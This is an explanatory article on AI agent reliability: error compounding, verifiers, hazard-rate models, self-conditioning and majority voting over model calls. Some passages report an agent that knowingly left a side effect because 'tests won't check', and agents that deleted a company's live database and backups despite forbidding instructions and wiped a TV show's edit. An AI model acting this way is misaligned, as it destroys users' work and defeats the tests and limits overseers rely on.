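# Error checking, self-correction training and scaffolding as ways to make general AI agents reliable

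## What an AI agent is and how it might be made reliable

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a goal by repeatedly choosing an action, using a tool and reading the result. While a chatbot answers a question and stops, an agent told to "fix this bug" may search through a program's files, change some of them, run the program and change the files again before it reports back. *AI Agents That Matter* gives an older, much broader textbook definition, under which anything that perceives its environment and acts on it is an agent, including a thermostat.

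In *Will we have AGI by 2030?* (80,000 Hours, March 2025, updated October 2026), Benjamin Todd writes that many software engineers had come to find coding agents extremely useful by early 2026, but that AI "remains unreliable". Users seem to agree. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) cites a worldwide study by the AI company Anthropic in which people raised unreliability more often than any other concern about AI.

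AI agents are unreliable partly because long tasks take many steps, and a mistake at one step can spoil the rest. One proposal for making agents reliable combines checks that catch errors, training that teaches the model to correct its own mistakes, and better software around the model.

### The agent loop

An agent consists of a model and a scaffold. The model is a neural network that, on its own, can only take in text and produce text. The scaffold, often called a harness, is the ordinary software around the model. It supplies tools, memory, instructions and checks, and it runs the loop in which the model works. A tool is any program that the model can run through the scaffold, such as a file search, a text editor or a web browser.

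*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The scaffold assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of the available tools, a description of the agent's working folder, and the user's request. The model then either writes a final message to the user, which ends the cycle, or requests a tool, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. If it requests a tool, the scaffold runs it, adds the output to the end of the prompt and sends the whole prompt back to the model. Each pass through the cycle is called a step, and the cycle can repeat hundreds of times.

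The model's record of the job is the text in the prompt, so a wrong conclusion from step 5 remains there at step 50, looking like an established fact. The text also has a maximum length, the context window, and when a job exceeds it, the scaffold replaces the record with a summary. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the guide to a competing coding agent, warns that detailed instructions from early in the conversation may get lost at that point. The loop ends when the model stops calling tools, whether or not the bug is fixed.

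### One bug, two agents

*Task-Efficient Agent Evaluation Using Cached Traces* (Johnson and Helm, 2026) includes summaries of two agents' attempts to fix the same small, real bug in Django, a Python toolkit for building websites. Two pieces of Django code, called validators, compare usernames with a pattern that should allow only letters, digits and a few symbols. The pattern ends in a dollar sign, which in Python matches the end of a text but also the spot just before a final line break, so a username with an invisible line break at its end gets through. The person who reported the bug also proposed the fix, which changes two lines to use stricter start and end markers in both validators.

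The first agent, System A, searched a folder that did not exist and got an error. It then found the right file and both validators. It wrote two short scripts to reproduce the bug, but both crashed because they lacked Django's settings. A third script avoided the problem by testing the patterns without Django. System A edited the two lines, used the third script to confirm that the new patterns rejected a trailing line break, and submitted its work. It never ran Django's existing tests. It also never showed that the old patterns accepted the bad username, so the script's result would have been the same if the bug had never existed.

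System B compared the old and new patterns on the same usernames. The old pattern accepted a username containing a line break, while the new one rejected it and still accepted ordinary names. After making the edit, System B ran the tests for all of Django's login and user-account code, and all 494 passed.

Both agents made the same two-line change, but they had different evidence that it was correct. If System A's edit had broken something elsewhere in the login code, nothing in its run would have revealed the problem.

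A verifier is anything that judges whether an output is correct, such as a test suite, a proof checker, a second model or a person. Verifiers can themselves be wrong, either by passing incorrect work (a false acceptance) or by rejecting correct work (a false alarm). Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes a false alarm in a flight-booking test, where the model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in an airline's policy. The test counted the attempt as a failure, although the solution was better for the customer than the one the test's designers had in mind.

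Developers can also use tests to train the model through reinforcement learning, which makes a model's behaviour more likely when it earns a high score. For bug fixing, they can give a model thousands of bugs, run the tests on every attempt, and adjust the model to produce more attempts like those that passed. Nobody has to write out the correct fix or explain how to find it, but the method does need a way to score each attempt.

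### Visible, silent and irreversible mistakes

System A's crashed scripts are the easiest kind of mistake to handle. The computer produced an error message, the scaffold passed it on, and the model tried something else. Scaffolds can make more mistakes visible to the model this way. In an example from *SWE-agent* (2024), an early scaffold for coding agents, the model proposed an edit to a neighbouring Django file that used two undefined names. The scaffold returned a list of the errors, a view of how the file would have looked, and an instruction to fix the edit command.

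Sometimes a mistake comes to light only because the agent checks for it. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches*, examined 400 bug-fixing and feature-writing runs by four models, averaging 70 steps each. In one run, the model wrongly assumed that a software library treats version 5.4 as equal to version 5.4.0, then corrected the assumption when a check it had written failed. Without that check, the error could have ended up in the finished code.

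Silent mistakes produce no such signal. *XYEval* (2026), a test of how agents respond to bad advice, uses the same username bug but adds a misleading suggestion from the user, who says that the validators are fine and that the agent should instead make the login form strip line breaks from whatever people type. This would appear to work, because the form would clean up bad usernames and a test that only submitted the form would pass. But the validators would still be wrong, and any other part of a website that relied on them would still accept bad names. *OmniCode* (2026), a benchmark for software agents, lists this "wrong-layer fix" among its typical errors, along with the partial fix, which here would mean correcting only one of the two validators.

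Researchers who study automatic program repair call a change "plausible" if it passes every available test and "correct" only if it fixes the fault. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) applies the distinction to security, where a repaired program can pass all its functional tests and still contain the vulnerability that the repair was meant to remove. Wang and colleagues found that one agent knowingly left a side effect in its code because, according to its written reasoning, "tests won't check". The tests did not check for the side effect, and the run counted as a success.

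Agents routinely form wrong beliefs during these runs. Wang and colleagues used a language model to extract every checkable statement about the task from the agents' reasoning and compare it with the evidence. After correcting for the model's false positives, they estimate that at least 9.6% of the statements were wrong. Of the 212 successful runs, 205 contained at least one wrong statement, but the agent later found its error or the finished code did not depend on it. The researchers traced the faults in the 188 failed runs by hand, and about two thirds of the failures led back to a specific wrong statement. An agent can therefore make errors and still succeed, as long as it corrects the few that would affect the result before it submits its work.

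That is of no use if the damage is already done. The Django agents worked in a sealed-off copy of the code, where a bad edit did no harm. Claude Code saves a copy of each file before changing it so that a user can go back, but Anthropic's guide states that this does not protect databases, outside services or software already in public use. *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* (Chandler, 2026) reports that in spring 2026 an agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental businesses. The agent was doing a routine job in the company's test environment and deleted the database in response to a mismatch in login credentials, despite instructions that forbade destructive commands. According to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*, a single command also removed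 the backups, and the outage lasted 30 hours.

The maker of PocketOS recovered its data, according to techyes' *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database in 9 seconds"* (2026), which also cautions that some details come from the chatbot's own account. A television production may not have recovered its work. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent with access to the production server that wiped a finished season and months of work with it. Actions like these have to be checked before they happen, because a test afterwards comes too late. For instance, a rule can require the agent to ask permission, or a second program can review each command and block the risky ones. Claude Code offers both kinds of check.

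### Capability and reliability

Capability is whether an agent can do a task at all, while reliability is whether it will do the task on a given attempt and detect a failure if it doesn't. Developers at Anthropic test the two separately. They start with tasks that an agent usually fails, to see what it can learn to do. Once it passes most of them, they keep running the same tasks to check that it still does.

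Two measures show the gap between succeeding sometimes and succeeding every time. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. Suppose an agent fixes a certain bug 75% of the time. Over three independent attempts, it has a 98% chance of fixing the bug at least once but only a 42% chance of fixing it every time. Pass@k is the relevant measure for a programmer who can try several fixes and keep the one that works. A company whose agent handles refunds needs to raise pass^k, since each customer gets a single attempt.

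Average success leaves out other things too. Imagine two agents that each fix 80 bugs in 100. One always fails on the same 20, all of them in code that deals with time zones. The other fails at random. The averages are equal, but the first agent's owner can send time-zone bugs to a human and trust the rest, while the second agent's owner has to check everything. Rabanser and colleagues, who borrow their approach from aviation and nuclear engineering, therefore divide reliability into four parts:

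- consistency, or whether the agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task
- robustness, or whether it copes with a reworded request or a tool that breaks down
- predictability, or whether its stated confidence matches its actual success
- safety, in the narrow sense of how much harm its failures do

Predictability matters especially for agents that work alone, because every run ends in a message from the model that can be wrong. In Anthropic's example, an agent reports "Your flight has been booked", but success depends on whether the airline's database contains a reservation.

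Capability and reliability are partly related, since an agent that always succeeds is also perfectly consistent. Among agents that sometimes fail, a strong one may be more erratic than a weaker one that is dependable within a narrow range of tasks.

One common measure, the time horizon, combines task difficulty with the chance of success. The research organisation METR sorts tasks by how long they take a skilled human. An agent's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds with a stated probability, usually 50% or 80%. An 80% time horizon of one hour means that the agent completes about four in five of the tasks that take an expert an hour. The agent itself may take only a few minutes to complete them.

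### The three-part proposal

The proposal is to reduce errors through checking, training and scaffolding, and the 494 tests that System A never ran show how these differ. Checking means having those tests, or some other verifier that can tell good work from bad. Training would make the model more likely to run the tests without prompting, interpret failures correctly and fix their causes. A scaffold could run the tests after every edit, without relying on the model to do so, and refuse to submit work that fails. Each part has a gap that another might fill. Tests don't fix the errors they find, a well-trained model may still fail to run them, and a scaffold that enforces poor tests will let through the errors they miss.

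Todd puts forward a version of this in a forecast about artificial general intelligence, by which he means AI that does almost all cognitive tasks better than humans. He lists four drivers of recent progress: larger base models, reinforcement learning that teaches models to reason, more thinking time for each question, and scaffolding that lets a model carry out multi-step tasks. In his account, checking is part of these drivers rather than a separate one. Reinforcement learning works best on problems with verifiable answers, but Todd adds that a model can grade answers itself, because judging a strategy is easier than devising one. When the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model through reinforcement learning, self-correction appeared as a by-product, and the model began to reconsider its answers and backtrack from wrong ones. Once agents succeed at some tasks, developers can reinforce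 those successes too.

Todd argues from a simple calculation that all this could matter suddenly. Booking a hotel takes tens of steps. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time will complete 20 steps without an error only about 10% of the time, whereas at 99% per step it will do so about 80% of the time. Todd calls this "the difference between not useful to very useful". Going from 90% to 99% is a bigger improvement than it looks, because it means eliminating nine of every ten errors. The calculation also assumes that any error ruins the task, but agents often recovered from errors in the runs that Wang and colleagues studied. If anything, that strengthens the case for self-correction, because an agent that fixes its mistakes can finish a long task without being nearly perfect at each step.

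The main doubt about the proposal is that checks and training signals may exist only for some kinds of work. Todd says the strongest case against his forecast is that reinforcement learning may not be able to teach long, ill-defined tasks, because no one can verify the answers clearly and quickly.

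## The mathematics of errors that accumulate over a long task

Todd's hotel-booking figures come from a formula that underlies most arguments about long tasks. Suppose a task takes n steps, an agent gets each step wrong with probability e, and a single wrong step ruins the whole task. If a mistake at one step doesn't change the chance of a mistake at the next, the agent gets the first two steps right with probability (1 − e) × (1 − e), and all n right with probability (1 − e)^n. For Todd's 20 steps, this gives 0.9^20, or 12%, at 90% accuracy per step and 0.99^20, or 82%, at 99%.

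*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) points out that even if an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, its chance of an error-free run falls below one half at 69 steps. By 100 steps the chance is 37%, and by 500 it is under 1%. It depends roughly on the expected number of errors, which is the number of steps, n, times the error rate per step, e. When that number is one, the chance of an error-free run is about 37%, whether the task has 100 steps and a 1% error rate or 1,000 steps and a 0.1% error rate. To have the same chance on a task ten times as long, an agent has to make a tenth as many errors per step.

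### LeCun's argument against language models

A language model writes its output one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Yann LeCun (2024), then chief AI scientist at Meta, treated each token as a step in *Objective-Driven AI*. He told a Harvard audience that every token has some probability e of taking the model outside the set of correct answers, so an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)^n. His slide concluded that such models are "doomed" and that the problem is "not fixable (without a major redesign)". The redesign he favours would first search for an answer that scores well against an objective and only then put it into words. PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* reported that he still held this view of the models in September 2025.

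The algebra is correct, so the argument depends on its two assumptions, that errors are independent and that the model never repairs one. LeCun himself called independence "a very strong assumption" in an interview (Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*).

The share of tasks an agent completes depends on whether its errors are independent, even when the average error rate is the same. Suppose an agent gets 1% of its steps wrong on average, over many tasks of 100 steps each. If the errors are independent, it completes 37% of the tasks. If they all fall in one task in a hundred, because the agent misunderstood that task from the start, it completes 99%. If each task contains exactly one error, it completes none.

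In *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one contributor raised an early objection to the assumption that errors are not repaired. A model reasoning in writing can put down a wrong answer, then revise it and end with the right one, so errors need not accumulate steadily. In *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, Miranda (2026) proposes testing whether measured results better fit LeCun's curve or the curve for a system that, after an error, has some chance of recovering at each step. If the second fits better, Miranda argues, the useful comparison is between language models with and without a verifier, and there is no reason to abandon language models.

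### Adding repair to the formula

Suppose the agent or its scaffold catches and fixes a fraction r of errors before they do harm. The error rate per step then falls from e to e(1 − r), and the chance of success over n steps is (1 − e(1 − r))^n.

An agent that makes errors on 2% of steps and repairs none of them completes a 100-step task 13% of the time. If it fixes nine errors in ten, the effective error rate drops to 0.2% and success rises to 82%. If it fixes 99 in 100, success rises to 98%. A model that made a tenth as many errors and repaired none would also reach 82%, so developers can work on either reducing errors or repairing them, whichever is easier. The repairs might come from the model, from an outside check or from voting among several attempts.

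Checks can also introduce errors through false alarms. Suppose false alarms lead the agent to replace 1% of its correct steps with wrong ones. Since 98% of steps are correct, this adds 0.98 percentage points to the effective error rate, raising it from 0.2% to 1.18%. Success over 100 steps then falls from 82% to about 30%. Catching more of the real errors would barely help, because even a check that caught all of them would raise success only to 37% if it produced the same rate of false alarms.

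The agent takes 49 correct steps for every wrong one, so a check that spoils a small share of the correct steps can do more harm than it does good by fixing most of the wrong ones. In this example, a check that catches 90% of errors adds more errors than it removes once it spoils more than about 1.8% of correct steps. For an agent with an error rate of 0.1%, the limit is about 0.09%. The more accurate the agent, the lower the check's false alarm rate must be. These limits assume that the agent changes a correct step whenever the check wrongly flags it. If the agent looks again and keeps its work, the false alarm only wastes time.

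The simple formula also leaves out how long a repair takes. Wang, Wen and colleagues account for this with a model in which an agent is clean, contaminated by an error it can still fix, or permanently failed. At each step, a clean agent has a 3% chance of becoming contaminated, and a contaminated agent has a 5% chance of failing permanently. If agents can't recover from contamination, they have about a 10% chance of lasting 100 steps without failing. That rises to about 60% if a contaminated agent has a 25% chance of recovering at each step.

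These numbers are illustrative, but they show that reliability depends on repairing errors before they become fatal. With a 25% chance per step of being repaired and a 5% chance of turning fatal, five in six errors are repaired in time. If the chance of turning fatal were also 25%, only half would be, and the agent's chance of lasting 100 steps would fall to about one in four. When an agent deletes a live database, as in the PocketOS case, the damage is immediate, so there is no time to repair the error first.

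Agents repair many of their own errors, but far fewer than nine in ten. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,403 errors from 1,259 runs in which agents operated websites and desktop programs. The agents recovered from 725 of them (52%) without outside help, often within a few steps. For example, an agent looking for flights typed "SEA" into the browser's address bar instead of the departure field, noticed the problem at the next step, and later reopened the airline's site to resume the search. In 172 of the recoveries, the agent gave no clear sign of having noticed the error. The recovery rate was 55% on a set of browser and desktop tasks and 33% on a separate set of web tasks, which a different agent carried out.

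A small model did much worse. *ReflectPO* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, recovered from only 19% of its wrong steps in two tests of tool use. In the example with a 2% error rate and 100 steps, a repair rate of 52% would give a success rate of about 38%, and a repair rate of 19% would give about 19%. These success rates are rough estimates, since an error that an agent never repairs may still be harmless.

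Agents also miss errors when they have evidence of them. Wang, Wen and colleagues had a language model annotate 95 failed runs by teams of agents. The fault typically entered about a fifth of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the task failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. The sample leaves out runs that a repair saved, but it suggests that agents in many failed runs had both the time and the information to make a repair.

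### A half-life for agents

Real tasks rarely divide into equal steps. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Oxford researcher Toby Ord therefore measured a task's length by the time a human would need to complete it. He proposed that an agent has the same small chance of failing in each minute of that time. This is called a constant-hazard model because the hazard rate, the chance of failing in the next stretch of a task given no failure so far, stays the same. The formula is still (1 − e)^n, with minutes in place of steps.

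If an agent's hazard rate is constant, the agent has a half-life, like a radioactive substance. This half-life is its 50% time horizon. An agent that succeeds on half of all one-hour tasks has a half-life of one hour. On a two-hour task, it has a 50% chance of getting through the first hour and, if it does, a 50% chance of getting through the second, so its chance of success is 25%. On a three-hour task, its chance is 12.5%.

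In this model, the 50% horizon determines all the others. If T is the 50% horizon, the chance of success on a task of length t is 0.5^(t/T). Setting this equal to a required success rate p gives t = T × ln(p)/ln(0.5). For p = 80%, t is 0.32 T, or about a third of the 50% horizon. This is consistent with the chance of completing three such stretches in a row, which is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51%. The 90% horizon is about a seventh of the 50% horizon, the 99% horizon is about one seventieth, and each further nine divides the horizon by about ten. An agent with a 50% horizon of eight hours would have a 99% horizon of about seven minutes.

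Ord compared his model with METR's results on 170 tasks, mostly in software and research engineering. His curve has one adjustable number and fitted about as well as METR's, which has two. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best AI system at the time, METR had estimated a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. The ratio between them is 0.25, while Ord's model predicts 0.32, but he considered the difference within the margin of error. He took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many parts that must all succeed, and that agents were not very good at recovering from mistakes.

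Humans did not fit the constant-hazard model. They succeeded on about half of the tasks that took 1.5 hours. With a constant hazard, they would have succeeded on 6% of 12-hour tasks, but they succeeded on more than 20%. One explanation Ord offered is that people are better at correcting their earlier failures.

### A falling hazard or a mixture of tasks

In February 2026, Ord changed his mind in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepting a new analysis of METR's data that used a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution. This curve adds a number k, making the chance of success 0.5^((t/T)^k). The hazard is constant if k is 1, falls as the task goes on if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. The estimated k was below 1 for every model. It was about 0.6 for most AI agents and about 0.37 for humans. Newer models had a lower hazard overall, but their k had hardly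 changed.

The table gives the chance of success that each value of k implies.

| Task length as a multiple of the 50% horizon | Constant hazard (k = 1) | Typical agent (k = 0.6) | Humans (k = 0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/100 | 99% | 96% | 88% |
| 1/10 | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 6% | 20% | 31% |
| 8 | 0.4% | 9% | 22% |

A lower k improves the odds of success on tasks longer than the 50% horizon and worsens them on shorter ones, so high reliability is limited to shorter tasks. With k at 0.6, the 99% horizon shrinks from one seventieth of the 50% horizon to less than one thousandth. For the agent with an eight-hour 50% horizon, that would be about 25 seconds.

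Relying on that number would be a mistake. METR's own curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull and implies a 99% horizon 20 times as long, so Ord concludes that 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain". The human figures are another reason for caution, because a k of 0.37 and a 50% horizon of 1.5 hours, taken literally, would mean that people are 99% reliable only on tasks that take less than a tenth of a second.

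*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that a falling hazard curve can appear even when the hazard is not really falling. A real fall would be encouraging, because an agent that survived the early part of a long task would be fairly safe for the rest. It might also be a sign that agents correct their early mistakes.

Suppose that half of all tasks are easy and half are hard. The agent has a constant 10% chance of failing in each hour of an easy task and a constant 50% chance in each hour of a hard one. It will succeed on 70% of one-hour tasks, 53% of two-hour tasks, 43% of three-hour tasks and 36% of four-hour tasks. Someone who treats these figures as the progress of a single typical task will calculate a 30% chance of failing in the first hour, 24% in the second, 19% in the third and 16% in the fourth. This calculated hazard falls only because the agent fails most of the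 long, hard tasks, so its successes at four hours come almost entirely from the easy ones.

Zhao proves that any Weibull curve with k at or below 1 can come from a mixture of tasks with constant hazards, and so can curves of METR's type if they are not too steep. Such curves can even come from tasks in which the hazard rises, as long as the tasks differ enough in difficulty. In one simulation, every task had a constant hazard, yet fitting a single Weibull curve to the results gave a k of 0.53, lower than the typical value for AI agents. Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote to his 2025 essay, noting that averaging over easier and harder tasks would make the hazard appear to decline.

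Repeated attempts at the same tasks can help separate the two explanations. If tasks differ a lot in difficulty, an agent will probably get the same result each time it tries a given task. Zhao used this pattern to reanalyse METR's data and found no evidence that the hazard falls, and signs that it rises for some of the strongest models. But this reading also assumes that the first hour of a long task is as hard as a task that takes only an hour.

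### The same steps inside longer tasks

Zhao tested the assumption on chains of simple arithmetic. The model starts with a number, multiplies it by the first entry in one list, adds the first entry in another, and repeats this with the following entries. A program can check every step and easily find where a chain first goes wrong. The 24-step version of each problem is the first 24 steps of the 48-step version.

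Qwen3-8B, with its reasoning switched on, attempted 100 such problems eight times at each length. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs (87%) when the problem ended there, but in 573 of 800 (72%) when the problem went on to step 48. The longer version lowered accuracy on 65 problems, raised it on 17 and made no difference on 18. Accuracy also dropped in three more experiments with new problems. In one of them, which used gpt-oss-20b at 48 and 96 steps, the gap was 31.5 percentage points.

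Qwen3-8B's errors were concentrated towards the end of the steps that the shorter and longer problems shared. Among runs with no mistakes through step 18, 1.8% went wrong in steps 19 to 24 when the problem ended at step 24, compared with 13.4% when it continued to step 48.

Much of the effect seems to come from the longer lists. When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the lists for 48 steps but asked for only the first 24 results, most of the drop remained, although the extra entries added just 144 tokens. On gpt-oss-20b, the longer lists accounted for about half of the drop, and asking for more results also lowered accuracy. Zhao could not tell whether the models had trouble finding the right entry in a longer list or whether their longer reasoning gave them more chances to make mistakes.

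The two models were fairly small and did arithmetic without tools, so the size of the effect may not carry over to agents. But if agents show the same effect, an error rate measured on short tasks will be too low for long ones, and putting it into (1 − e)^n will give an overly optimistic forecast.

### Errors that lead to more errors

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, began with the optimistic side of the formula. Solving it for the number of steps gives n = ln(s)/ln(1 − e), where s is the required chance of success and e is the chance of an error at each step. For a 50% chance of success, an agent that is right 98% of the time per step can manage tasks of about 34 steps, rising to 69 steps at 99% and about 690 at 99.9%. The improvement from 99% to 99.9% would look negligible on a test of single questions, yet it makes the achievable task ten times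 as long. The illusion in the title is that progress has slowed, when small gains on short tests may be large gains on long tasks.

The calculation assumes a constant error rate, an assumption that Sinha and colleagues tested. They gave models a list of five-letter words, each paired with a number. In each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total, which required no planning or outside knowledge. All but the two smallest models were almost perfectly accurate on the first turn, and larger models kept going for longer. But even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. With a steady accuracy of 99% per turn, a model's chance would not drop below 50% until turn 69.

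The error rate rose during the task. Two likely reasons were that the text in front of the model was getting longer and that it was filling up with the model's own mistakes. To separate these effects, the researchers rewrote the record of earlier turns so that a chosen share of the answers were wrong. When the record had no errors, accuracy at turn 100 was below its starting level in the smaller models but nearly perfect in the largest ones. Adding errors lowered accuracy in all the models, and more errors lowered it further. Larger models therefore handled long texts better, but their own earlier mistakes still made them less accurate.

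The researchers call this self-conditioning. Their explanation is that models learn in training to produce the most likely continuation of a text, and after a series of wrong totals, another may be likely.

Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on, by contrast, were just as accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have trained the models to produce correct results rather than likely continuations. They also suggest that leaving the reasoning from earlier turns out of the prompt may have helped, because the models then worked out each turn afresh. The models' written reasoning did not refer back to their earlier answers.

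Reasoning also let models do far more in a single turn. In another version of the test, the models had to add up many words at once and be right at least 80% of the time. Without reasoning, even very large models could not handle more than about six words. With reasoning, two 2025 models did much better: Claude 4 Sonnet handled 432 words and GPT-5 handled 2,176. By the compounding formula, GPT-5's result corresponds to about one uncorrected error in 10,000 steps. Such a low error rate is hard to reconcile with LeCun's claim that compounding is a flaw that only a redesign could fix, at least on a task this simple.

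Reasoning did not remove every cause of a rising error rate. In Zhao's experiments, Qwen3-8B also used reasoning, and it still made more mistakes on the same steps when the lists were longer.

Agents show signs of the same problem. Wang, Wen and colleagues cite results from SWE-agent, in which GPT-4 eventually made a successful edit 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% of the time once an edit had failed. Part of this gap may come from difficult tasks, which cause both the first failure and the later ones. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) controls for difficulty by comparing runs of the same model on the same task. It measures how far the tools used in each run overlap with the usual tools for the task, on a scale from 0 to 1. On tasks where a model sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed, the overlap averaged 0.64 in the successful runs and 0.59 in the failed ones. In the same data, according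 to Wang, Wen and colleagues, an unusual tool call raised the chance that the next call would be unusual by 22.7 percentage points. Nobody has yet run the most direct test, which would steer some drifting agents back and see whether they succeed more often than the rest.

The experiments suggest that a scaffold could reduce errors by clearing the record of earlier steps. Sinha and colleagues found that removing earlier turns from the prompt reduced self-conditioning in models without reasoning, whereas telling the models to verify their answers did not fully solve the problem. Zhao gave Qwen3-8B steps 25 to 48 as a new problem, starting from the correct result of step 24, and its error rate fell back to the level of a short task. This worked because the starting value was right. If a scaffold clears the record but carries a wrong value forward, the agent will start the next stretch with that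 error and have less evidence that anything is wrong.

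## Voting among repeated attempts

A scaffold that clears an agent's record is more likely to carry the right value forward if it requests that value several times and keeps the most common answer.

The idea is older than language models. In lectures given in 1952 and published in 1956 as *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, the mathematician John von Neumann asked how to build a dependable computing machine out of parts that sometimes fail. One of his components, the majority organ, takes three inputs and outputs whatever value at least two of them share. If three copies of a part are each wrong 1% of the time and fail independently, the majority is wrong only 0.03% of the time.

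In von Neumann's machine, the part that counts the votes can fail too, so a single final vote is no more reliable than the part that takes it. He therefore sent every signal along a bundle of wires. After each operation, a "restoring organ" took majority votes among the wires, which pulled a mostly correct bundle closer to full agreement. With enough wires, the designer could make the machine's errors as rare as necessary, provided the parts were fairly reliable. The neuroscientist Warren McCulloch recalled in *Reliable Systems Using Unreliable Units* that von Neumann was unhappy with this result because it required better neurons than he could expect in real brains.

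The calculation depends on what von Neumann called the "simplified probability assumption", that every part fails with the same fixed probability at each operation, regardless of what the rest of the machine is doing or which other parts have failed. If three copies share a fault that appears on the same input, all three fail together and voting does not help.

### One call for every move

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used voting to help a language model solve a very long version of the Towers of Hanoi puzzle. The player must move a stack of disks of different sizes from the first of three pegs to the third, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for D disks takes 2^D − 1 moves, so 20 disks take 1,048,575. Leading models that wrote out the whole solution at once had done well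 with up to five or six disks but failed with more.

The researchers' system, MAKER, makes a separate model call for every move. The prompt contains the rules, the previous move, the current position of the disks and a strategy. The strategy is to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the previous move did not involve it, and otherwise to make the only legal move that does not involve it. The model replies with its move and the resulting position, and the scaffold passes these to the next call. No call contains the reasoning from earlier ones, so a long or error-filled record can't mislead the model.

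For each move, the scaffold sends the same prompt repeatedly until one answer leads every other by k votes. Two replies count as votes for the same answer only if both the move and the resulting position match exactly. Ordinary software counts the votes and practically never miscounts, so MAKER does not need von Neumann's bundles.

The scaffold also discards any reply that is longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, and asks again. It doesn't try to repair formatting errors, though many could be fixed, because the researchers had noticed in early trials that when a model gets the format wrong, its reasoning about the move is often confused too.

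### How many votes a long task needs

Suppose each reply is right with probability p and all the wrong replies are identical. This is the worst case for the vote, since different wrong answers would split the wrong votes. With each reply, the right answer's lead goes up by one with probability p or down by one with probability 1 − p, until it reaches k or −k.

Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer k ahead. If it contains j wrong votes, it contains j + k right ones, so its probability is p^(j+k) × (1 − p)^j. Now turn every right vote into a wrong one and every wrong vote into a right one. In the new sequence the wrong answer wins, and the probability is p^j × (1 − p)^(j+k). The original sequence is (p/(1 − p))^k times as likely as its mirror image. Every winning sequence has such a mirror image, so these are also the overall odds that the right answer wins. Written as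 a probability, they give

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

At p = 0.99, right replies outnumber wrong ones by 99 to 1, so each extra vote in the required lead, k, makes a wrong choice about 99 times rarer. The vote picks the wrong move about once in 10,000 moves at k = 2, once in 970,000 at k = 3 and once in 96 million at k = 4. Over 1,048,575 moves, k = 3 gives slightly more than one expected error and a 34% chance of a perfect run. At k = 4, that chance rises to 99%.

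By the same arithmetic, k grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. At p = 0.99, a task 99 times as long needs a lead one vote larger to keep the same chance of success, so k = 5 would be enough for 100 million steps. Each step takes about k/(2p − 1) replies on average, or 4.1 when k = 4. The total number of calls therefore grows only a little faster than the length of the task.

The number of replies needed rises steeply as the model gets less accurate. For a 90% chance of finishing the million moves, a model that is right 90% of the time needs a lead of eight votes and about ten replies per move. A model that is right only 60% of the time needs a lead of 40 votes and about 200 replies per move. If the model is right less than half the time and there is only one rival answer, voting favours the wrong answer.

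Developers more often apply voting to whole solutions, for example by generating many complete programs and choosing the most common output. This works for questions with short answers, because different lines of reasoning can arrive at the same number. It becomes impractical when the answer is itself a long list of steps. At 99% accuracy per step, only about one in 23,000 attempts at a 1,000-step solution is right throughout. With enough attempts, the right solution would still get the most votes, because any particular wrong one is even rarer. But for the 20-disk puzzle, the number of attempts per correct solution would have more than 4,500 digits.

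### A million moves without an error

Before the full run, Meyerson and colleagues measured how often various models got a single move wrong. They could do this cheaply because they knew the right answer to every move. Error rates barely changed as the number of disks grew. OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model, made the fewest errors, but gpt-4.1-mini, a small model without extended reasoning, was accurate enough that using it would be much cheaper overall. The open model gpt-oss-20B had the lowest projected cost, but the researchers chose gpt-4.1-mini because its provider was more dependable.

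The researchers aimed for a 95% chance of success, for which the formula gave a required lead of k = 3 votes. That lead is enough if the model gets no more than about 0.36% of moves wrong. In the full run, about one in a thousand of gpt-4.1-mini's shorter replies was wrong. The run took more than 3.1 million calls, at least three for each move, and by their estimate cost thousands of dollars less than it would have with the other proprietary models. All 1,048,575 moves were correct.

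Most moves took only three votes, but move 10,241 took 18. On one peg, the list of disks ran from 14 at the bottom to 2 at the top. In some replies, the model read the list from the wrong end, mistook disk 14 for the top one and moved disk 13 onto it. It recorded the resulting position in two different ways, so the scaffold split the votes for this move between two answers. The right answer eventually won the vote.

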